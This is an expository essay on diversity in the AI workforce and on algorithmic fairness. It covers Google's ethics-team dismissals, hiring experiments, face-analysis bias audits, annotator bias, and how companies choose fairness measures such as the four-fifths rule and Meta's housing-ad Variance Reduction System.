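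Surveys differ on how often women cite care responsibilities, but they cover different groups of women. In a British survey by Oliver Wyman, the consultancy that published *Women In UK Tech Could Unlock Up To £3.5 Billion In Growth*, 25% of women said they left technology because of a lack of advancement, 17% because of inadequate recognition and 15% because of unequal pay. Only 3% mentioned caring for others. McKinsey cites a figure for women who leave the workforce altogether, 42% of whom give care responsibilities as the reason they do not return. A woman who moves from a software company to a bank, for example, has left technology but is still in the workforce.

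Neither figure shows how men would answer. If just as many men leave because they cannot get promoted, lack of promotion does not explain why women's share falls. The best test would be to follow men and women who started similar jobs in the same year and record who left, when and for what.

### Staff who raise fairness problems

Employees who find a fairness problem usually depend on managers to act on it, and those managers also control their pay, promotion and permission to publish. In November 2018, while working at Google, Meredith Whittaker helped organise a walkout of 20,000 staff over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Washington Square News (2019), a student newspaper, reported that Google then retaliated and told her to give up a post at the research institute that published *Discriminating Systems*, which she co-wrote. Google denied retaliating.

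The best-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had co-written a study showing that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind Google's search engine and today's chatbots. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), they warned about the models' energy use and about training data too large for anyone to check for racist and sexist content. They also warned that research money was going into making models bigger rather than better, and that the models could mislead people by producing convincing text.

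Google told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. The two sides disagree about almost everything else, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both accounts. Gebru wrote that the company's policy and public relations staff knew about the paper before the authors started writing and gave no feedback for two months. By her account, a senior manager then suddenly ordered its withdrawal, and she could not learn who had objected. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors submitted the paper for internal review one day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks. He also thought it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

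Both could be right about the timing, since people can know about a paper long before anyone submits it for formal review. Dean's complaint about missing research drew more doubt. The paper cited 128 works, and Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told who was consulted in the review, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. Gebru also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because managers faced "zero accountability". Gebru said one manager gained nothing from hiring 39% women, compared with about 14% across the organisation.

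Google treated the conditions as a resignation and ended Gebru's employment immediately. Gebru calls this a firing, and told Fortune (2020) that managers had given the email as the reason. She resigned only if offering to leave later, on agreed terms, counts as resigning. Either way, Google removed a leader of its ethics team during a dispute over criticism of one of its most important technologies.

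More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the effect on staff, but Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) reports that Gebru saw no plan in his memo to hold anyone accountable. At least two engineers resigned, including a director who had been there for 16 years, according to AI News (2021).

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, five weeks after suspending her access to its systems. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that the company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reports that Mitchell had publicly criticised how Google treated Gebru, and wrote that the company was punishing the team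 for the distress Gebru's firing had caused. Taking the documents could have broken the rules even if managers were also glad to see a critic go, and the public statements do not show which mattered more in the decision.

In the same week, Google put Marian Croak, another black woman, in charge of its responsible-AI work, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021). Dean told staff he was sorry for how he had handled Gebru's exit but did not apologise to her directly. The company also promised to tie executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals and to double the number of human resources staff working on retention, according to NDTV.

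Other companies later cut or broke up their ethics teams. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept its central Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of the members to generative AI. Reassigning ethics staff can bring them closer to the products, where they may have more effect, but it also leaves fewer people whose main job is to look for problems.

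### Changing who is hired and kept

Researchers have organised some of the support themselves. Women in Machine Learning has held a yearly workshop since 2006, and Black in AI, which Gebru co-founded, mentors black researchers and publicises their work. These groups give people contacts and an audience they might not get through their own departments. It is hard to measure how many people the groups keep in the field, because those who join are likely to be more committed to it than those who do not.

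Carnegie Mellon has clearer results. It stopped requiring programming experience for admission to computer science and looked for leadership experience instead. Women's share of new students rose from 7% in 1995 to 42% in 2000, with no drop in grades or test scores. West and colleagues credit the admissions change alone, but the university also changed its introductory courses and worked with high-school teachers during those years, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The result still shows that a department can raise women's share of its intake within five years without wider social change.

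Employers can also change how they judge people. Amer and colleagues cite research on public-sector hiring in Brazil, where women's scores and their share of new hires rose after the government required impartial selection methods. Their own results suggest that someone other than the interviewer should assess candidates' code. Balanced shortlists are less reliable, because a hiring manager who uses the same standards as the person or program that drew up the list will usually reject the women added for balance.

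The sociologist Alexandra Kalev and two colleagues studied company-wide diversity programmes at 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002, measuring the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Diversity training and judging managers on diversity in their performance reviews had little effect. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The largest gains came when companies made a particular person or committee responsible for progress. The study was observational, so companies that did this may already have been more serious about diversity, but the findings fit Gebru's complaint that nobody at Google was accountable. They also suggest that the performance reviews Google promised afterwards may have little effect.

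### The end of hiring goals

In 2020 Google set a goal of increasing the share of its leaders from under-represented groups by 30% within five years. In February 2025 it told staff that it would stop setting such goals, and said that as a federal contractor it was reviewing its programmes in light of recent court decisions and presidential orders. The month before, President Trump had ordered contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that break discrimination law. A company that certifies this falsely can face heavy penalties.

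The legal argument against hiring goals resembles the EEOC's case against the EEO-1 form. Critics say a manager who has to meet a goal may be tempted to choose people by race or sex, which the Civil Rights Act forbids. The recruiters Weisshaar and colleagues interviewed did count a candidate's race and gender in the candidate's favour, which gives the critics some support.

Supporters of goals rely on Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987, which let employers adopt temporary plans to correct a clear imbalance in jobs that had traditionally excluded a group. The Court did not overrule those decisions when it ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, but many companies now doubt that the decisions would survive a new challenge. Measures that treat every applicant alike, such as recruiting from more universities or assessing code without seeing applicants' names, are much safer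 legally.

By 2026 the EEOC had sided with critics of such goals. European companies have also retreated, though without the same legal pressure. Many of the senior leaders McKinsey interviewed said the environment had worsened and gender parity had become a lower priority at most organisations.

The loss may be small where the programmes did little, and many companies told McKinsey that theirs had brought no lasting results. But in senior hiring, if pressure to diversify offset bias against black applicants, that bias may now reappear, and white women may lose their advantage. Black applicants for junior jobs have less to lose, because employers called them back far less often than white men even when the pressure was greatest.

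## Whether the makeup of a team changes what it builds

A common argument for a more diverse AI workforce is that it would build fairer systems. Someone on a diverse team may notice a problem that colleagues miss, because it affects people like them. People from different groups may also make different mistakes, some of which cancel out when a team combines its work. Their priorities may differ too, with some more willing to give up accuracy for fairness. A large experiment supports the claim that different groups make different mistakes, but it found no sign that women or minorities write less biased code. The evidence on whether people notice problems that affect their own group comes mostly from case studies and interviews. Priorities do differ between groups, but only slightly, and in the United States a person's politics predicts their priorities at least as well as race or sex does.

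### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test. The researchers had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer then applied the program to 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions in total. The researchers could compare these predictions with real scores because the OECD had already tested the people in a survey of adult skills.

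Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large university and did the task as graded homework. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience, although 31% had worked as software engineers at a well-known company. Another 60 were freelancers, who averaged almost four years of experience.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- The control group received training data from an unrepresentative sample, a common problem in real projects.
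- A second group received data from a representative sample.
- A third group received the unrepresentative data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth group received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting for such a sample.

The flaw in the data worked against women. In their registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the flawed sample as people who fit the stereotype about who is good at maths. A program trained on this sample will find a larger difference between men and women than exists. The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy within each group.

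They checked the finished programs by comparing predictions with true scores, and by giving each program pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender to see how much the prediction changed. The two checks can disagree. A program may lower its prediction for a woman and still be right on average, if women in the survey scored lower. A program that doesn't use gender may still underestimate women because of the other details it uses.

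Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs, and about a third of that benefit came from the engineers' own behaviour, because better data led them to work longer and respond more to rewards. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers, or engineers who showed little bias on an implicit association test wrote less biased code than others. The test measures how readily a person connects men, rather than women, with careers. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, suggests otherwise, although the article says that individuals were about equally biased whatever their race or gender.

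The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered, but did little to reduce their bias. The technical guide reduced bias in the programs of engineers who understood it. But most engineers did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

### Why a mixed team can be more accurate

The experiment did find one advantage of diversity. Engineers from the same group tended to make the same errors, and this was clearest for gender. If one man's program overestimated an applicant, another man's program probably did too. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

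A short calculation shows why. Let s² be the variance of each engineer's errors, which measures how widely they scatter, and let r be the correlation between the errors of two engineers. The variance of the average of their predictions is

Var(average) = (s² + s² + 2rs²) ÷ 4 = s²(1 + r)/2

Suppose two men's errors have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of their average error is 95% of the variance of one man's error, so adding the second man barely helps. If a man's and a woman's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 75%. These correlations are illustrative, but a lower correlation always leaves less variance, including in larger teams. With n engineers, the variance of the average error is s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, where s² is the variance of one engineer's error and r is the correlation between any two engineers' errors. This never falls below rs². With a correlation of 0.9, even a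 hundred engineers would have just over 90% of the variance of a single engineer.

The gain is in accuracy, and it does not necessarily make the system fairer. Variance measures how far errors scatter around their average, while the average error shows whether a program systematically underestimates a group. If a man's program and a woman's program both underestimate women by 10 points, the average of the two will too. Better accuracy can help indirectly, because fairness measures conflict less as predictions improve, but it does not remove a bias that all the programs got from the same data.

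It is also unclear how often real teams would get this benefit. The engineers worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. In a company, one person often writes the code and others comment on it, which is different from averaging the predictions of two independent programs. A company could also make errors less correlated by using different methods or data, whoever the engineers were.

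The finding about individual bias has limits too. Only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were black or Latino, while 52% were East Asian and 28% were white. The flaw in the data concerned women, so the experiment could not test whether black engineers are better at avoiding bias against black people. Many of the engineers were beginners, and the researchers recruited 60 freelancers, not the 200 they had planned. They warn that many of their results may be specific to this setting.

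The study's biggest limitation is that the engineers had little to decide. The researchers had already chosen what to predict, which data to provide and how to judge the result, so an engineer who thought maths scores were the wrong thing to predict could not choose something else.

### Noticing a problem

A person's experience seems more likely to matter when someone has to think of asking whether a system works for everyone. The best-known example began with Joy Buolamwini, a black graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has described how face-detection software failed to register her face until she put on a white mask.

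In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that labels a face as male or female. They first looked at two standard collections of photographs that researchers used to judge such software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up less than 8% of each, so a program could mislabel all of them and still score above 90%.

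Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection of photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, chosen because women hold many of the seats there. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type. The researchers used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades. The worst program got the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong, when random guessing would get about half wrong. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

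The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
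|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Public naming probably helped, since all three companies in the first study released new versions within months and improved most for darker-skinned women. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had measured their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Error rates also depend on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%.

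Both studies are now out of date as guides to particular products, because IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020 and the technology has improved a great deal. But *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested five systems, including Microsoft's, Amazon's and Face++'s, and found that all were still less accurate at recognising women's gender than men's, and less accurate for women from the Global South than for women from the Global North. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) builds on the same line of research to measure gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI.

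Labelling gender is also a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person, which is what police use face recognition for. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 programs. When they compared one photograph with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program. When they searched a large database, the fairest programs were also among the most accurate, so companies do not have to choose between fairness and accuracy. NIST still publishes results by age, sex and race in its *FRTE Demographics*. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches in the United States by March 2026. One of those arrested,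 Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in detention for a carjacking, even though video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

*Gender Shades* is harder to interpret as evidence that researchers' identities matter. Buolamwini's experience clearly led her to the question. But researchers had already reported in 2012 that face-recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, black people and the young, and NIST had found in 2015 that gender-labelling software worked less well on women. Buolamwini and Gebru's advance was to look at skin type and gender together. One success cannot show how long other researchers would have taken to do the same, or how many problems diverse teams have missed.

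The case also supports outside testing at least as much as it supports diverse product teams. Neither author built the products, although Gebru was then at Microsoft's research arm. The companies fixed much of the problem within months, far too quickly for a change in staff to explain it. IBM and Microsoft stressed better data. Of the companies that responded in public, only Microsoft put much emphasis on more diverse hiring.

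An experiment with ordinary people gives some support to the idea that people's identity affects whether they notice bias. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar showed 769 participants the training images for a prototype that recognises emotions. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed nothing wrong until they saw the system make biased mistakes. Black participants were more likely than white participants to see the bias in the images, but often only when the unhappy faces were black. People may therefore notice an insulting portrayal of their group more readily than the group's absence, which was the main flaw in the older face collections.

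A more diverse team would still need data on outcomes by group, because some problems are invisible to any one person. People can tell when software fails to detect their face, but a defendant with a high COMPAS score cannot tell from that score whether the program wrongly flags black people more often. ProPublica needed thousands of records to find out. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) found that 89% of survey participants knew that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm that they had encountered it, and 37% were unsure.

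There is less evidence from inside companies, and most of it relies on what practitioners say. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) is based on interviews conducted in 2024 with 25 people working on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One interviewee recalled that having a deaf colleague made the team rethink how people would interact with the product. Others said that teams with both men and women had spotted features that treated men's experience as the default.

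These examples are plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether the systems were fairer or compare the teams with less diverse ones. Participants volunteered or were recommended by a colleague, and 20 of the 25 were white. Other research on software teams finds that diversity can also cause misunderstandings and conflict, which slow decisions. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), also based on practitioners' accounts, treats a team of similar people as a warning sign of bias. That seems a reasonable use of the evidence, since a warning sign is a reason to test a system more carefully, not proof that anything is wrong with it.

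### Different priorities

Even people who notice the same problem may disagree about how much it matters. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 743 people who matched the US population on traits such as age, sex and race, 755 online workers of the kind who label data, and 175 AI practitioners. Removing inattentive participants left 516, 607 and 140 people in the three groups. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values, rated some of them for particular systems, such as one that screens loan applicants, and said which should take priority when two conflicted.

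Practitioners had different priorities from the public. They rated most of the values as less important than the public did, but they were more likely to put fairness in their top five and less likely to put safety or performance there. Safety was the public's most common choice, at 76%. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost equally. The practitioners may not be typical, because most answered an open call on Twitter, and people who care about ethics are more likely to do that.

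Women and black respondents rated most of the values, including fairness, as more important than other respondents did. Practitioners gave lower ratings than the public, and the low number of women and black people among them explained about 15% of the difference. Hiring more women and black people might therefore bring these values more attention, but most of the difference would remain.

Political views mattered more when people had to make a choice. Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness before performance. People who said they had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to do so, although they were more likely to put fairness before privacy. About half of the practitioners were liberal, compared with a quarter of the public, and this explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups judged fairness. A company that hired more women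 and minorities with the same politics as its current staff might change its trade-offs very little.

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to read that correcting bias either is or is not part of a programmer's job, and then asked how strongly they intended to correct it. On a seven-point scale, programmers who favoured equality between groups scored about 5.6 or 5.7 whichever text they read. The others averaged 3.7 after reading that correcting bias was not their job and 5.0 after reading that it was.

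Women in the study were more egalitarian than men on average, but the effect of the text did not differ significantly by gender. Making it part of someone's job to address bias may therefore do more than changing who has the job, at least for people who do not already care about bias. But the study measured only what participants said they would do, right after they had read what experts supposedly expected of them. In Cowgill's experiment, where engineers had to write real code, a reminder about bias did little to reduce it.

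### Who labels the examples

Priorities also enter a system through annotators, who decide which examples count as offensive or dangerous. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues studied how people in the United States judge offensive posts. Conservative annotators and those with more racist beliefs were less likely to label anti-black posts as toxic, and more likely to give that label to posts in African American English, a dialect that many black Americans speak. A filter trained on their labels would leave up more abuse of black people and take down more posts by black people.

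An earlier study by Sap and colleagues suggests that different instructions can reduce the problem even when the annotators stay the same. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was in African American English.

Developers usually combine several annotators' labels into one, often by majority vote, which can hide disagreement between groups. If a conversation offends most members of a group that makes up 15% of the annotators, and nobody else, it will be labeled harmless under majority vote. Google researchers built a data set called DICES, released in 2023, to avoid this. More than 100 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations, and the data set keeps every rating together with the rater's age, sex and race. A developer can then see who objected, but must still decide how many objections make a conversation unsafe.

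Chatbot developers also ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. For the 2024 PRISM project, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The ranking of the models depended partly on where the raters lived, so a company that recruits raters in one country may choose a model that people elsewhere like less.

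Making raters more diverse is not enough if the answers they choose between are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. A rater who is shown two answers that reflect the same values cannot express a preference for different ones. The people who decide which answers to compare, and who write the raters' instructions, can therefore limit the influence of even a very diverse group of raters.

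### Whether identity is a good guide to views

Critics of diversity hiring object that identity is a poor guide to what a person thinks. The surveys largely support them. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, race, sex, age, education, politics, experience of discrimination and the kind of system in question together explained only about 12% of the variation in how important people considered fairness. *'It wasn't me'* found a difference between men and women that is large for such research, but if the scores roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman would be more egalitarian than a randomly chosen man only about 70% of the time. An employer who hired women to get egalitarian views would often be disappointed, and it would be unfair to expect one black engineer to speak for all black people.

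The objection is weaker against the argument that people notice different problems, because what they notice depends on experience rather than opinion. The deaf colleague in Brazil or Portugal did not need a particular view of fairness for the team to see that its design assumed everyone could hear. Experience also varies within groups, and a company can get some of the same knowledge by consulting affected people or testing its product on them. But outsiders usually see a product late, when changes are expensive, whereas a colleague can raise a problem while the team is still deciding what to build.

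The case for fair representation does not depend on whether a team's makeup changes what it builds. Jobs in AI are well paid and influential, and the hiring experiments show that employers treat equally qualified applicants differently because of race and sex. That is unjust to the applicants even if they would have written the same code as the people who got the jobs. Nobody asks white men to prove that hiring them makes algorithms fairer, so it is odd to ask it of everyone else. This argument supports removing unfair barriers more clearly than it supports choosing people by race or sex. It also means that women and minority staff don't have to justify their jobs by finding bias, which Gebru's experience at Google suggests can be risky.

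## How companies choose fairness measures for their own products

An employee who notices a fairness problem has to persuade the company to measure it. Product managers, executives or paying customers usually choose the measure, and the company's fairness specialists can mostly only advise. Teams tend to choose a measure they can calculate from data they already have, without losing much revenue or delaying a launch. Courts and governments can push a company towards a different measure, although the ones they prefer also have faults.

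Most evidence from inside companies comes from interviews, and companies limit who can give them. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and interviewed 25, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. Many others declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, so the interviews are better evidence of how these decisions go wrong than of how often they do.

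### Who proposes a measure

Madaio and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 practitioners from three technology companies and helped teams plan how to test whether their product worked equally well for different groups. A few teams had an obvious measure. Speech-recognition teams, for example, already measured the share of words their software got wrong, and could calculate this separately for each group. Most teams had no such measure. One team's product, which suggests the next words as people type, was normally judged by how often users accepted the suggestions. The team thought this missed the harm a bad suggestion could do, so they invented measures of quality and of how serious the failures were.

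Teams often disagreed about measures because they disagreed about what the product was for. On one team building software to detect fraud on money-transfer platforms, the fraud specialists wanted it to be as strict as possible, while the business side did not want to flag almost every client. A team member said the argument nearly became "a literal fight", and that the team eventually gave in to the commercial view. The team's technical manager said that the customer, meaning the company running the platform, defined the best measure. Nobody asked the people whose transfers the software might wrongly block. They shared the business side's interest in fewer false alarms, but had no way to object if false alarms fell more heavily on one group.

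Fairness specialists have little control over which measures their companies use. *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 fairness experts from universities and industry, using recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, as its example. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports the interviews in more detail. One expert said that a project or product manager usually defines what counts as success. Another said the definition often comes from higher up because the law on protected groups differs between countries. Specialists who can choose prefer simple measures that they can explain to executives, and comparing groups is easier to explain than most alternatives. One expert accepted that a simple measure might be worse but thought it could lead to a better one later.

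### What the data allow

To compare groups, a team has to know which users belong to each. Many teams don't, because their company's privacy rules stop them from collecting users' race, sex or age. A manager in the study by Madaio and colleagues doubted that the company had any approved way to collect such data. But these rules also protect users, because a database of their race or religion could do harm if someone leaked or misused it.

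Several teams considered collecting test data from their own colleagues. The makeup of the workforce can therefore affect a product through its test data, as well as through what employees notice or believe. If a company employs few black women, its test data will include few black women. One practitioner pointed out that the data would cover only people who type and talk like those building the system. Teams also chose which groups to test partly by convenience. One team had quickly improved its product for speakers of British English, who are not a marginalised group, because the fix was easy.

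Publicity also affected the choice. Practitioners asked how a failure would look in a headline or whether it might go viral. One ranked speakers of African American English above speakers of British English on both likely harm and likely bad publicity, so concern about publicity can lead to the same priorities as concern about harm. This is less likely for people who seldom use social media or whom journalists ignore. The order in which products reach different markets matters too. A team member worried that speakers of less profitable languages might get a useful feature two years late and fall further behind.

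When they don't know which groups people belong to, some specialists measure inequality across everyone instead. One expert Smith interviewed used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to see how unevenly a platform spread attention among the people who posted on it. This can show that a few musicians get nearly all the listeners, but not whether women are missing from those few. Asking users directly is also difficult. One expert said the company thought asking users about unreleased products was too great a publicity risk, even if they signed nondisclosure agreements.

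### Revenue, deadlines and the power to stop a launch

Several of these experts described a similar way of handling the conflict with revenue. The company decides how much business performance it is willing to lose, and the team then looks for the fairest model within that limit. If F(m) is the fairness of a model m and L(m) is the loss from using it, the rule is

maximise F(m), subject to L(m) ≤ c

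where c is the largest loss that managers will accept. Suppose a team has three models:

| Model | Loss of user engagement | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 12 percentage points |
| B | 0.4% | 6 percentage points |
| C | 1.5% | 2 percentage points |

If managers accept a loss of up to 0.5%, the team chooses B. If they instead require a gap of no more than 3 points and ask for the highest engagement within that limit, the team has to choose C. The figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends on which limit managers set first. The first rule protects the company's revenue but, unlike the second, sets no maximum gap for users. All three experts who described this approach used the first rule, and one of them set no fixed limit on unfairness because a model with no unfairness is impossible.

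Making a product fairer does not always cost a company money. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues often encountered the fear that a fairer model would be less accurate, but did not find this to be true. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This approach works when unfairness drives away customers, but it is harder when a harmful feature is profitable. A former intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. The intern never saw anyone find that proof.

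Product managers control the time and staff for a fairness test, and executives set the launch date. Teams often consulted fairness specialists only after training the model, when it was too late to fix a serious problem. A former engineer said that no vice-president was willing to delay somebody else's launch over an ethical issue. One director had never consulted the company's fairness team and said fairness problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A few interviewees described a compulsory assessment at the start of a project, with sensitive uses needing a committee's approval. Most had no such process and said they were in a worse position than privacy and security staff.

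Smaller teams seem to do less. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) is based on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries, most of them in teams of 4 to 12. Sixteen left fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines, six treated it as negotiable, and only four put it first. Three used explicit fairness measures, 11 relied on ordinary measures such as overall accuracy, and 12 did little or no evaluation. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness measure, as the tests of face-analysis software showed. Some interviewees were researchers in fields such as remote sensing, where fairness between people may not arise, but others worked in banking and health care. Several said they would have dealt with fairness if the client had asked.

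### Hiring software and the four-fifths rule

Employers who buy hiring software have a reason to ask about bias, because applicants can sue them for discrimination. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold automated assessments of job applicants, including questionnaires, games and video interviews. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) reports that 15 mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or unequal effects of their own assessments. Three vendors (HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire) named the four-fifths rule. All the vendors that made concrete claims focused on equal outcomes and compliance with that rule.

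HireVue and pymetrics explained their method in some detail. They built a model and compared its results across groups. If the gap between groups was too large, they removed or gave less weight to the inputs most closely linked to race or sex, then tested the model again before using it on real applicants. Both reported that this could greatly reduce the gap with little loss of accuracy.

The rule is practical for vendors because it requires only the number of people in each group who pass. Equalized odds would require knowing how well rejected applicants would have done the job, which nobody can observe. Meeting the rule can also spare a vendor's customers an expensive study, because the Uniform Guidelines generally require an employer to show that a test predicts job performance only if the test has an adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for some group.

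But a lottery would also pass, at least with enough applicants, and it doesn't measure who can do the job. Most of the websites did not make clear whether the vendor had checked that its assessments worked. Vendors generally let the employer decide what to predict, such as sales or performance reviews, and eight built assessments from data about the employer's past and current staff. If managers have rated women unfairly, a model can learn to favour people who resemble the men they rated highly. Adjusting the pass rates afterwards does not correct what the model has learned about who is a good employee. The vendors reply that human recruiters have the same faults, and Raghavan and colleagues accept that no objective measure of a good employee exists.

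The four-fifths rule offers less legal protection than it seems to. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that computer scientists turned a rough guide for enforcement agencies into a definition of illegal discrimination. Neither passing nor failing the rule decides a discrimination case in court. Their account of the law is sound, although two of the three worked for Parity, a company that checks algorithms and stood to gain if compliance took more than a simple calculation.

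A court first has to decide whom to compare. In a case about women firefighters in Brooklyn, the relevant population might be Brooklyn's or the whole city's, and that choice can decide the case. The person suing must then link a particular practice to the gap between groups. Courts prefer tests of statistical significance, which measure how easily chance could produce such a gap. Even if the gap is clear, the employer can argue that the practice is necessary for the business, and the person suing can reply that a less discriminatory one would work as well.

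The four-fifths rule and a significance test can disagree. If an employer accepts 7 of 10 men and 5 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.71, which fails the rule, but chance could easily produce that difference. If it accepts 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, which passes, even though 500 fewer women were accepted and the gap is about seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

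The ratio also depends on which outcome the vendor counts. Suppose a screening test passes 99% of men and 95% of women. The impact ratio is 0.96, but women are five times as likely to fail. Watkins and colleagues add that programmers often compare a minority with the majority, whereas the original rule uses the group with the highest rate. If Asian applicants have the highest rate, comparing black applicants with white ones will understate the gap. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may not count if the sample is small, but programmers tend to leave out these exceptions when they turn the rule into code.

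The federal government has recently turned against the Guidelines, so vendors may lose the official basis for a threshold that never fully protected them. They will probably keep calculating impact ratios because New York City's audit law requires these ratios.

### Meta's housing advertisements

A government lawsuit led Meta to adopt its measure. An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Meta's software then decides which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of violating the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing. The department objected to the targeting options, a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and the delivery software. Meta settled the same day without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty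 under the act, and, more importantly, to drop the tool and build a system to make delivery more even.

Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. The "variance" is the difference in makeup between the audience eligible to see an advertisement and the audience that sees it. If women are 50% of eligible users but receive 62% of the views, the variance for sex is 12 percentage points. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system repeatedly measures the variance and adjusts how much Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf to show the advertisement to more users as the campaign runs. Meta does not ask American users their race, so it estimates the racial makeup of each audience from surnames and postal areas, and adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy.

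The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results and reported that Meta was meeting its targets. Few companies have accepted such precise fairness targets or outside verification of them.

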